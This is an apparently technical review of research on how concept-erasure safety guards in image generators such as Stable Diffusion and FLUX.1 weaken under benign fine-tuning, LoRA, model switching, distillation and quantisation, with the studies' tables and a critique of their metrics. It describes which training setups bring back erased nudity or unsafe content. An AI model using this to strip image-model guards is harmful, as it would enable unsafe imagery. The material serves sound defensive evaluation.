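People fine-tune image generators to teach them, for example, an illustrator's style or a company's products, and this also changes any guard stored in the weights. Two research groups reported in late 2024 that harmless training images can bring back content a guard had suppressed. Later studies tested more guards and looked for ways to make them survive fine-tuning.

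### What the training objective leaves out

Fine-tuning usually continues the generator's original training on new pictures. The trainer adds noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a picture, and the denoiser learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$ and the caption $c$:

$$L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\rVert^2.$$

The average covers only the new pictures and captions, so it contains no reward for keeping "nudity" erased.

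This explains why nothing preserves the guard, but not why the weights would move in an unsafe direction. Suppose a second loss, $L_{\text{safe}}$, is low while the erasure works. If $g$ and $g_s$ are the gradients of the two losses, a training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g$ and changes the safety loss by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}}\approx-\eta\,g\cdot g_s .$$

When the gradients are perpendicular, the step doesn't affect the erasure. When they point in opposite directions, every step that improves the new pictures also weakens the erasure. This could happen if the erasure damaged something the model uses to draw harmless pictures. For example, a model that can no longer draw nudity may also draw skin and limbs less well, and restoring the old weights may be the quickest way to improve its portraits.

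Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, analysed a simplified model in which the noise prediction is a linear function of the latent. They showed that the part of the fine-tuning gradient that lies in the erased directions has a size of at least

$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the latent and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the erased directions and those in which the new data push the model. They conclude that some return is inevitable whenever the two overlap at all. The bound doesn't quite support this, because $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap of any fine-tuning direction. If even one of those directions is perpendicular to the erased ones, $\gamma$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Whether the result extends to real, nonlinear generators is also an open question, as they acknowledge.

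### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, the trainer updates every weight of the denoiser. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. A matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 numbers. With rank 8, $B$ has 768 rows and 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows and 768 columns, so the trainer adjusts only 12,288 numbers, about 2 per cent as many. The result is a small file that people can share, attach and remove.

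LoRA can cancel the effect of an erasure even though it leaves the erased weights in $W_0$ unchanged, because the generator uses the sum of $W_0$ and the LoRA update. A small update can be enough when the erasure was itself a small change. Experiments disagree about which kind of training does more damage.

### The first measurements

Suriyakumar and colleagues published their results in October 2024. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen concepts from the same domain, such as other celebrities when they had erased 100 celebrities. To test for unsafe content, they used I2P prompts that were at least 70 per cent likely to give an inappropriate image, and had Q16 judge the results. The percentages of images that showed the erased content were:

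| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Unsafe content, before | Unsafe content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 | 89.3 | 40.3 | 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

The seventh method, SDD, damaged the model so badly when erasing unsafe content that there was nothing useful to test. Scissorhands and SalUn find the weights that matter most for a concept and then retrain them.

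ESD, EraseDiff and Scissorhands lost most of their effect on both unsafe content and celebrities. UCE barely changed, but it was already weak on unsafe content, with almost two thirds of the images unsafe before any fine-tuning. Its result on celebrities is more impressive, because training on harmless data hardly brought them back, even though Lu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues had recovered many concepts from UCE models with their probes.

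Fine-tuning on other celebrities is harmless but fairly close to the erased concept, so these rates may overstate how often the concept would return after training on landscapes. But the concept sometimes returned without being requested. After erasing cars and other objects, Suriyakumar and colleagues requested an aeroplane and got a car. They found such unrequested returns with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD on at least one task.

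Kim, Choi and colleagues reported a similar failure in *Safety Alignment Backfires* (December 2024), with training data less closely related to the harm. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD or SDD, then fine-tuned the models for 5,000 steps on one of three sets of cartoon-style pictures. The Pokémon set shows no humans, the Naruto set comes from a Japanese comic series, and the third set has 1,000 illustrations from the website Danbooru, some suggestive but none explicit.

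The test used four sets of prompts, from explicit requests to the vaguer ones of I2P, and NudeNet judged the images. The image-level unsafe rates, in per cent, were:

| Guard and type of training | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, full | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
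| ESD, separate modules | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD, full | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| SDD, separate modules | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the guards in every case, and the closer the training images were to the erased concept, the more the guards weakened. But every fine-tuned model with a guard produced fewer unsafe images than the corresponding model without one.

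Most of the increase came from explicit prompts. After full fine-tuning on Danbooru, the rate for the ESD model rose from 24 to 71 per cent on one explicit set, but only from 7 to 18 per cent on I2P. With SDD and LoRA, the rate on harmless prompts about people also rose, from 1 to 19 per cent, above the original model's 14 per cent. Small differences mean little because NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for body parts, but this rise of 18 percentage points is large.

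### Why the suppressed content returns early

During fine-tuning, nudity returned before the model had properly learned the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues suggest that the weights first move back towards their state before the safety training and only then adapt to the new pictures. In a second experiment, which supports this, they fine-tuned a guarded model on five photographs of sports shoes, then attached the resulting LoRA module to the original, unguarded model. With an explicit prompt, 62 per cent of the images were harmful, compared with 32 per cent for a module trained without the guard. The first module had apparently learned to counteract the guard as well as to draw the shoes.

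The return of nudity depended on the number of training pictures. With very few pictures, nudity returned early and then declined as the model overfitted to them. With larger sets, it kept rising, to about 70 per cent in the worst SDD runs. Testing only the final model may therefore give a different result from testing during fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1 on the Pokémon pictures. When they asked for a signed portrait, the share of images with a signature rose from 3 to 25 per cent, although the training pictures had no signatures. They interpret this as fine-tuning undoing a restriction that FLUX.1's developers had trained into it. But the developers have not disclosed how they trained the model for safety, so this is weaker evidence than experiments in which the researchers installed the guard themselves.

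### Training the guard and the task separately

The remedy in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, called Modular LoRA, stores the guard in one LoRA module, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$. The operator detaches it, trains a task module $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$ on the original model, and attaches both for use:

$$W^{\star}=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}.$$

The guard is absent while the task module is trained, so training does not push the module to reverse it. With separate modules (see the table above), the average unsafe rate after fine-tuning was 6.1 per cent for ESD and 1.8 per cent for SDD, compared with 17.1 and 29.1 per cent for ordinary LoRA training. The model learned new subjects about as well as with full fine-tuning.

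Protection against a broader range of harms was less complete. On prompts for harmful content in general, Q16 flagged 82.0 per cent of images from the original model and 41.4 per cent with the ESD module. After fine-tuning, it flagged an average of 48.7 per cent with separate modules and 66.6 per cent with ordinary LoRA training. Keeping the modules separate therefore prevented most of the loss of protection, but the ESD module had only about halved the share of flagged images before fine-tuning.

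The two modules are trained separately, so they could still interfere with each other. The main tests covered only cartoon styles. The method also relies on whoever fine-tunes the model to detach and reattach the guard. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can do this itself, but someone who downloads the model may never attach the guard. Kim and colleagues describe their method as an intermediate solution.

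### SPQR: eleven guards under three kinds of training

SPQR, a benchmark by Alam and colleagues, tests guards on safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness to benign fine-tuning. The 2026 revision tests eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, four of them also on the larger Stable Diffusion XL and two on Stable Diffusion 3. A comparison with human labels supported the use of LLaVA-Guard and NudeNet as detectors.

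The tests used three fine-tuning profiles:

- The standard profile updates the whole U-Net for 10 to 20 passes through the data.
- The moderate profile updates only the cross-attention layers, for 3 to 8 passes.
- The lite profile trains LoRA modules for 1 to 3 passes.

Alam and colleagues used about 5,000 pictures and captions from COCO as general training data. For the multilingual test, they used COCO captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, with about 5,000 pairs per language. For the domain test, they used about 5,000 artistic images and about 5,000 medical ones, including X-rays. They tested the models with harmful prompts from existing collections, so the multilingual results cover training in another language but not prompts written in one.

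The table below gives the robustness scores, where higher is better. The last two columns are averages over the languages and over the two domains, with full fine-tuning.

| Method | General, full | General, cross-attention | General, LoRA | Multilingual, full | Domain, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
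| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| EraseDiff | 0.726 | 0.692 | 0.942 | 0.502 | 0.865 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.619 | 0.571 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| Scissorhands | 0.477 | 0.712 | 0.960 | 0.464 | 0.822 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
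| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

RECE held up best when the model was fine-tuned on general data, and FMN, which suppresses the model's attention to the concept's words, did worst. AdvUnlearn, the adversarially trained version of ESD, did almost as badly, so training a guard to resist hostile prompts does not necessarily keep it working after fine-tuning on harmless data.

Multilingual training weakened most guards more. ESD's average score fell from 0.684 to 0.291 and RECE's from 0.980 to 0.740, while MACE's rose to 0.756. Scores also varied widely between languages. FMN scored 0.710 after Spanish training but 0.042 after Hindi training, and SPM scored 0.756 after French training but no more than 0.246 after training in any other language. The published settings list a single random seed, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

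The guards ranked in nearly the same order on the other models. After fine-tuning on general data, ESD scored 0.603 on Stable Diffusion XL and 0.559 on Stable Diffusion 3, and UCE scored 0.861 and 0.850.

After general fine-tuning, FID improved for all eleven methods and the CLIP score did not fall for any of them, so an operator who checks only picture quality would notice nothing wrong. The improvement was very large for guards that had badly damaged the generator, such as EraseDiff. Training that repairs a damaged generator may also restore its ability to draw harmful pictures, so quality and harm could rise together.

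Alam and colleagues combine the four scores into a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. Their text gives RECE a combined score of 0.608 on general data, but their table gives 0.956. The table's figure should be used because it follows from the four separate scores. FMN's combined score is 0.392.

The main robustness scores come from ViSU prompts. After the same general training, the scores on two further collections of harmful prompts, I2P and the deliberately adversarial Ring-A-Bell, included:

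| Method | ViSU | I2P | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.905 | 0.727 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.819 | 0.726 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.670 | 0.384 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.607 | 0.020 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.100 | 0.011 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.497 | 0.016 |

A guard can therefore seem stable on one set of prompts and fail on another. ESD and UCE lost much of their apparent robustness on the adversarial set, while MACE scored higher there than on ViSU.

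### What a robustness score of 0.149 means

The scores look like shares of protection that survived, but the formula gives them another meaning. If $\Delta_h$ is harmfulness after fine-tuning minus harmfulness before, the score is

$$R=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\Delta_h)}.$$

When nothing changes, $\Delta_h=0$ and $R=0.5$. A score above 0.5 means that the model became safer. Alam and colleagues define safety as $1-h/100$, so harmfulness $h$ runs from 0 to 100. Solving the formula for the change gives:

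| Test | R | Implied change in harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RECE, general data | 0.980 | −3.9 points |
| ESD, general data | 0.684 | −0.8 points |
| ESD, multilingual data | 0.291 | +0.9 points |
| FMN, general data | 0.149 | +1.7 points |
| AdvUnlearn, Ring-A-Bell prompts | 0.011 | +4.5 points |

If the scores are taken literally, the largest rise on general data is less than two points on a scale of 100, and full fine-tuning on COCO made seven of the eleven models safer. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a general collapse of safety. They also differ from those of Suriyakumar and colleagues, who found that the rate of unsafe images after ESD rose by 29 points, although they used different training data, prompts and a different detector.

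The formula also conflicts with other scores in the same paper. SalUn's safety score before fine-tuning was 0.998, which means a harmfulness of 0.2 points. Harmfulness could therefore fall by at most 0.2 points, and $R$ could not exceed 0.55. But SalUn's $R$ was 0.726 after full fine-tuning and 1.000 after LoRA, and the LoRA score would require a fall of more than seven points. Unless the safety and robustness scores come from very different prompts, the printed formula can't have produced these numbers. They would make more sense if 1 meant no change, but Alam and colleagues give no such formula.

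The tables in the paper and its supplement do not list the unsafe rates after fine-tuning, so the size of the losses is unknown. FMN's score of 0.149 and RECE's score of 0.980 do not measure the share of protection that each guard kept. The scores are still of some use for ranking the guards, because the order of the combined scores hardly changed when Alam and colleagues altered the weights, the normalisation or the steepness of the robustness formula.

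In a small experiment, Alam and colleagues applied three erasure methods a second time after fine-tuning. They report that this recovered 86 per cent of the original safety level for RECE, 81 per cent for ESD and 60 per cent for FMN, which suggests that an operator can undo much of the damage by repeating the erasure. However, the RECE result adds to the uncertainty, because if RECE had lost almost nothing, as its score implies, the second application should have ended much closer to 100 per cent.

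### Is LoRA safer?

Alam and colleagues conclude that LoRA generally does less harm than full fine-tuning, because it changes the model only within a small subspace. Their scores support this clearly for SalUn, EraseDiff, ESD, Scissorhands and STEREO. RECE, MACE and FMN scored about the same with both. Three methods did worse with LoRA than with full fine-tuning: SPM (0.571 versus 0.684), UCE (0.819 versus 0.942) and AdvUnlearn (0.087 versus 0.159).

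The comparison also favours LoRA in two ways. The full fine-tuning ran for several times as many passes, and the supplement gives the same learning rate, $10^{-4}$, for all profiles. Kim and colleagues trained LoRA modules at that rate, following a widely used software library, but used a tenth of it for full fine-tuning. In SPQR's tests, a higher rate lowered robustness. LoRA's advantage may therefore come partly from shorter and relatively gentler training.

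Larger LoRA modules did more damage. When Alam and colleagues raised the rank from 4 to 16 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score fell from 0.981 to 0.867 for ESD, from 0.923 to 0.671 for UCE, and from 0.742 to 0.398 for SPM. At rank 16, UCE and SPM scored well below what they did after full fine-tuning.

It may matter more how the guard is stored. Kim and colleagues compared three combinations with ESD and the Pokémon pictures, using a NudeNet classifier that judges the whole image:

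| Safety training | Later fine-tuning | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| Full | LoRA | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.9% | 20.0% |

LoRA fine-tuning did the most damage when the guard was itself a LoRA module, and none when the guard was spread over the full weights. The model that was safest before fine-tuning was the least safe afterwards. SPM also stores its erasure in small adapters, which may explain its poor result with LoRA.

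That explanation does not cover UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights directly. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that erased concepts did not return when they applied LoRA fine-tuning after UCE, but returned slightly after full fine-tuning. SPQR found the opposite order. An operator can't assume from the type of fine-tuning alone that a guard will still work.

### Preparing a guard for later training

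In *The Illusion of Unlearning* (CVPR 2025), George, Dasaraju and colleagues tested how long erasure lasts when a model is fine-tuned on ten other concepts in succession. Their tests covered objects, artistic styles, celebrities and unsafe content. They report that erased concepts returned even after training on general or unrelated material, and propose stability measures that others have since used to compare remedies.

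One family of remedies rehearses the later training in advance. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)\big),$$

which is the safety loss after a simulated fine-tuning step instead of before it. In practice, the simulation may take many steps, and the developer adds a term that preserves ordinary pictures. The calculation is expensive because it has to account for how today's weights affect tomorrow's training. ResAlign, which Li, Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, belongs to this family. So does Meta-Unlearning, which also links the erased concept to related harmless ones, so that relearning the concept damages those as well. A guard of this kind may be less reliable when the real training differs from the simulated training.

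Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoid the simulation. Projected gradient unlearning (PGU) is a short extra round of training for a model from which a concept has already been erased. The developer chooses "retain concepts" that look like the erased one, such as pearls, eggs and table-tennis balls for a golf ball, and records the denoiser's activations while it processes prompts for them. In each layer, the method finds the main directions of those activations, enough to account for a chosen share of their total strength, usually 50 to 90 per cent. If $P$ is the projection onto these directions, each training step uses

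$$g_{\perp}=g-gP$$

in place of the gradient $g$. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is the first axis, the step uses (0, 4). One hundred such steps take about six minutes.

Aladawi and colleagues argue that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, because the retain concepts share visual features with the erased concept and the protected directions therefore include those that would bring it back. But their algorithm applies the projection only during the extra round, so the guarantee doesn't follow. A user who fine-tunes the finished model uses ordinary gradients, which can move the weights in any direction.

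They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Van Gogh's style and golf balls. Following George and colleagues, they fine-tuned each model in ten stages, starting with the concepts closest to the erased one. They counted the concept as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30 per cent of the images and the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's. With ESD-u, which leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, the results were:

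| Measure | ESD-u alone | With PGU | With Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, stage of revival | 6 | none | 7 |
| Van Gogh, highest recognition rate | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Golf ball, stage of revival | 1 | 4 | none |
| Golf ball, highest recognition rate | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Training time | – | 6 minutes | 2 hours |

PGU prevented the Van Gogh style from returning but only delayed the return of the golf ball, which contradicts the claimed guarantee. The margin for the style was narrow. Many of the Van Gogh percentages are consistent with a sample of 21 images, in which case one more recognisable picture would have taken the rate above 30 per cent. Aladawi and colleagues also tried four values for the share of activation strength and reported the best. With either the lowest or the highest value, the style returned at stage 8.

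For golf balls, using other sports balls as the retain concepts delayed the revival only to stage 2, whereas using objects that look like golf balls delayed it to stage 4. This reliance on visual similarity would make the method hard to apply to a category such as violence or hate, which has no single appearance. Aladawi and colleagues did not test any harmful category, so it is unknown whether PGU would preserve a safety guard.

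Some models did not need PGU. Van Gogh's style never returned after erasure with ESD-x, UCE or Receler, which adds small adapters trained against adversarial prompts. Golf balls did not return with Receler either, but with ESD-x they returned at stage 4 whether or not the model had been through PGU. PGU also made no difference to golf balls with UCE, because it can only protect an erasure that has worked, and the classifier still recognised golf balls in 80 per cent of UCE's images before any fine-tuning.

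## Moving a guard to another base model

Fine-tuning changes only a generator's weights, while a new base model also changes its design and often the text encoder and latent format. If the school in the earlier example replaces Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the larger SDXL, some parts of its guard will work as before, but others will need refitting.

### Which parts fit the new model

The school can keep a word list, a prompt filter with its own text encoder and a classifier for finished images, because these need only text or pixels. Lee and colleagues note that a prompt filter's refusals are largely independent of the image model. But, as after fine-tuning, a prompt that passes the filter may produce an unsafe picture with the new model.

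Guards that alter embeddings depend on the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.x represents each token with 768 numbers, Stable Diffusion 2.x uses a different encoder with 1,024, and SDXL joins the outputs of two encoders for a total of 2,048. FLUX.1 uses T5 embeddings with 4,096 numbers per token, and uses CLIP only for a summary of the whole prompt. A safety direction of 768 numbers therefore has the wrong length for most newer models. Even when the lengths match, a direction that represents "violence" in one encoder has no particular meaning in another. Thresholds may also need changing, because the deletions tested by Park and colleagues did more damage in some encoders than in others.

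A guard inside the denoiser depends on the denoiser's layers. ESD-x retrains a U-Net's cross-attention layers, but FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers because its text and image tokens share the same attention. LoRA modules must also match the shape of the weights they modify. A module for Stable Diffusion 1.5's cross-attention takes text embeddings with 768 dimensions, so it cannot process SDXL's, which have 2,048.

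A mismatch in latent format can be harder to notice. Stable Diffusion 1.x and SDXL both use four-channel latents, but SDXL uses a retrained autoencoder, so the same numbers decode to different pictures. A latent detector moved between them would run without an error, but on latents unlike those it was trained on. The same detector would fail to run on FLUX.1, whose latents have 16 channels. InGuard avoids the problem by using a separate detector fitted to each model.

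The guidance scale also affects how strong an erasure is. In the earlier ESD example, the guided predictions of the original and edited models differed by 4.5 at a scale of 7.5. The difference is proportional to the scale, so it shrinks to 1.8 at a scale of 3 and to 0.6 at a scale of 1. Settings counted in steps can fail completely when the new model uses fewer steps. For example, a guard that makes no correction during the first ten steps would never act in a model that finishes an image in four.

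### Moving is not refitting

Papers use words such as "transfer" and "generalisation" for two different tests. The first is moving a guard, which means applying it to a new model exactly as it was fitted to the old one. This shows whether an operator would still have protection immediately after switching models. The second is refitting, which means repeating the fitting procedure on the new model to see whether the method is worth repeating. A method can do well when refitted even if its fitted guards are useless on other models. The erasure methods that Alam and colleagues tested on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, for example, had to be refitted.

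Jing and colleagues tested PromptSafe, which places learned vectors in front of the prompt, on several base models. When they trained new vectors for each of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2 and 2.1, the unsafe rates were very low on all four. They also used the version 1.4 vectors on other models without retraining. The vectors remained effective on version 1.5, which has the same text encoder. They worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL but still suppressed some violent and political images.

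This loss seems large for sexual content, although Jing and colleagues describe it as moderate. On SDXL, the unsafe rate for sexual prompts fell "by over 18%", which could mean percentage points or a relative reduction. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it fell from 72.6 to 2.0 per cent, a drop of 71 points or a relative reduction of 97 per cent. One of SDXL's two encoders is the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which may partly explain why any protection carried over.

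Base models also differ in how often they produce unsafe images without a guard. In the same study, Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on filtered data, had an unguarded unsafe rate of 48.8 per cent for sexual prompts, well below version 1.4's. But its rates were higher than version 1.4's for violent prompts (34 against 28 per cent) and political prompts (36 against 33 per cent). A low rate after a switch may therefore come from the new model and not from the guard.

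### AlignGuard and SPOT

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, trained a guard from pairs of pictures. A language model writes an unsafe prompt and a safe version of it, and the generator that is to receive the guard draws both. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, a method developed for language models, in which a model learns to prefer one output to another. For a safe picture $x^+$ and an unsafe picture $x^-$, the loss is

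$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(\ell_\theta(x^+)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+))-(\ell_\theta(x^-)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-))\big]\Big).$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the error of the model being trained when it predicts the noise added to a picture, $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's error, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the model predicts the noise better than the original does for the safe picture and worse for the unsafe one. Liu, Chen and colleagues apply the loss once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe one, so that the model draws the safe picture for either prompt. The training produces a LoRA module.

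The training images come from the generator itself, so a new generator needs new images. CoProV2 has 15,690 training pairs, which means generating about 31,000 images for each model. The same prompts can be reused.

Lee and colleagues tested AlignGuard, their own method SPOT and several other guards on three versions of Stable Diffusion. They used the same language model and image checker for SPOT on all three, so SPOT was moved without refitting. They do not state which AlignGuard weights they used on SDXL, but these were almost certainly refitted, because a module for version 1.5 would not fit SDXL.

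The table below gives these I2P results, along with those for PromptSafe and for CALM, the guard by Park and colleagues. "Original" marks the model that the others are compared with. CALM's rates come from a small set of adversarial prompts for nudity, so they are not comparable with the other rates.

| Guard and prompts | Model | Moved or refitted | Unsafe, no guard | Unsafe, with guard | Relative reduction |
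|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSafe, sexual prompts | SD 1.4 | original | 72.6% | 2.0% | 97% |
| PromptSafe, sexual prompts | SDXL | moved | – | – | "over 18%" (perhaps points) |
| SPOT, I2P | SD 1.5 | original | 36% | 6% | 83% |
| SPOT, I2P | SD 2.1 | moved | 35% | 6% | 83% |
| SPOT, I2P | SDXL | moved | 31% | 4% | 87% |
| Latent Guard, I2P | SD 1.5 | original | 36% | 16% | 56% |
| Latent Guard, I2P | SD 2.1 | moved | 35% | 15% | 57% |
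| Latent Guard, I2P | SDXL | moved | 31% | 12% | 61% |
| AlignGuard, I2P | SD 1.5 | original | 36% | 11% | 69% |
| AlignGuard, I2P | SD 2.1 | refitted | 35% | 12% | 66% |
| AlignGuard, I2P | SDXL | refitted | 31% | 8% | 74% |
| CALM, adversarial | SD 1.4 | original | 79.7% | 7.6% | 90% |
| CALM, adversarial | SDXL | refitted | 69.6% | 24.1% | 65% |
| CALM, adversarial | FLUX.1 | refitted | 73.4% | 43.0% | 41% |
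| CALM, adversarial | SANA 1.5 | refitted | 39.2% | 16.5% | 58% |
| CALM, adversarial | OmniGen2 | refitted | 62.0% | 19.0% | 69% |

SPOT and Latent Guard performed no worse on the new models, as we would expect from guards that check only prompts and finished images. All three generators are U-Net models from the same family, so the test doesn't show how the two guards would perform with a transformer such as FLUX.1.

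Lee and colleagues write that AlignGuard produced safe images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but failed to do so consistently on SDXL, where it let through violent, shocking and illegal content. They support this with example pictures, but their measurements do not show a general failure. AlignGuard's unsafe rate was lower on SDXL than on version 1.5 for I2P (8 per cent compared with 11) and Unsafe Diffusion (11 compared with 16), and slightly higher only for CoProV2 (9 compared with 7). The guard may still be weak in those three categories, since overall rates can hide this. But the pictures alone do not show this, because anyone looking for failures would find some on any model with an unsafe rate of 8 or 11 per cent.

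The supplement to *AlignGuard* also reports good results on SDXL. On 8,000 prompts covering 200 concepts that were not in CoProV2, the guard reduced the unsafe rate from 41 to 6 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 45 to 6 per cent on SDXL. It made the pictures slightly less varied on SDXL but not on version 1.5. These figures come from the guard's developers. Lee and colleagues' safety results for version 1.5 match the developers' to two decimal places, so they may have been copied rather than measured again.

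### CALM on newer models

CALM's 210 pairs of unsafe and harmless terms are plain text, so they can be reused with any model. Its corrections use the terms' embeddings, which Park and colleagues recalculated with each new model's text encoder. This takes no training, but it is still refitting, and is marked that way in the table.

CALM removed a smaller share of unsafe images on every new model than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It did worst on FLUX.1, where 43 per cent of the images still contained nudity. Even so, it had a lower rate than Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE on all four:

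| Model | No guard | Safe Latent Diffusion | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 69.6% | 70.9% | 30.4% | 24.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4% | 64.6% | 72.2% | 43.0% |
| SANA 1.5 | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0% | 55.7% | 32.9% | 19.0% |

All of these rates are consistent with a sample of 79 images. If that is the sample size, SAFREE prevented only one unsafe image on FLUX.1, and CALM's lead over SAFREE on SDXL is five images. The evidence that SAFREE fails on FLUX.1 is stronger because Xue and colleagues also found no benefit there, although SAFREE did help on Stable Diffusion 3.5, another transformer.

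It is unclear why CALM does worse on FLUX.1, but of its two corrections, the one to the text embeddings is the more likely weak point. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 30 prompts per trial, removing that correction raised the unsafe rate from 6.7 to 28.9 per cent, while removing the other raised it only to 10.0 per cent. The other correction changes the difference between predictions with and without the prompt. It could also contribute to the worse result, because the openly released versions of FLUX.1 have guidance trained into them and do not normally calculate that difference.

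CALM also made pictures match their prompts somewhat less well, with the text-match score falling from 0.311 to 0.286 on FLUX.1 and from 0.324 to 0.296 on SANA 1.5. SAFREE's apparent success on OmniGen2 came with a larger fall, from 0.268 to 0.194, so some of its pictures may have counted as safe only because they did not match the prompt. Park and colleagues call the study preliminary and do not claim that CALM works on every architecture. The prompts covered only nudity, so CALM's effect on violence or hate in these models is unknown.

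### Faster sampling

An operator can also change how a model runs without choosing a new one. In few-step distillation, a student model learns to make pictures like its teacher's in a few steps instead of dozens. *Haste Makes Waste?* reports that distilled models produce more unsafe content, and that running an ordinary model for fewer steps has the same effect.

The researchers also tried three ways of combining concept erasure with distillation: erasing the concept from the student, erasing it from the teacher before distillation, and transferring the teacher's edit to the student. All three were significantly less effective than erasure on a full-step model, so neither moving an erasure to a few-step model nor refitting it there gives the usual protection. The researchers attribute this to few-step models behaving differently during generation from the models the erasure methods were designed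 for. Weak guidance may contribute, since many few-step models use little or no guidance, and a lower guidance scale reduced the erasure's effect in the ESD example.

In its developers' tests, DICE was the only method that both significantly reduced unsafe content and preserved image quality on models that had already been distilled. The method is new, so an independent test would be useful.

Lu and colleagues found that the choice of sampler can matter even when sampling runs for the full number of steps. An operator who changes the sampler, the number of steps or the guidance scale should therefore repeat the safety test.

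### Merged adapters

AlignGuard trains a separate LoRA module for each harm category, then merges them because modules loaded together can interfere with one another. To merge them, it runs 100 unsafe prompts through every module. For each neuron, it finds the module that responded most strongly on the most prompts and copies that module's neuron into the merged one. Using 10 prompts instead of 100 raised the unsafe rate on CoProV2 only from 7 to 8 per cent, so the merging does not need much data.

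Enlarging the merged module from rank 4 to rank 16 lowered the unsafe rate from 7 to 3 per cent, but FID rose from 71.0 to 77.7 and the CLIP score fell from 32.3 to 31.0.

These tests combine safety modules with each other, while users more often want to add a style module. The Modular LoRA tests are closer to this case, but their good results depended on training the style module without the guard. People who download a style module usually can't tell whether it was trained that way.

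*AlignGuard* recommends permanently merging the safety module into the weights before release, so that users cannot simply detach it. Modular LoRA requires the guard to stay separate, because the operator has to detach it before fine-tuning. A company releasing a model must therefore choose between a guard that is hard to remove and one that is easier to preserve during later training.

### Quantisation

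Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7. Four bits allow 16 values, spaced 0.1 apart. If an erasure raises one of these weights from 0.31 to 0.33, quantisation rounds both values to 0.3 and the edit disappears. If it raises another from 0.34 to 0.36, the two values round to 0.3 and 0.4, and the edit becomes five times larger. These errors may largely cancel out across many weights, but rounding does not specifically preserve the edit.

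The effect of quantisation on the safety of image generators seems to be largely unmeasured. *Chameleon* (2026), which introduces a quantisation method for these models, tested image fidelity and prompt adherence but did not test safety-relevant prompts. It warns operators not to assume that safety results for the full-precision model still apply to the quantised one.

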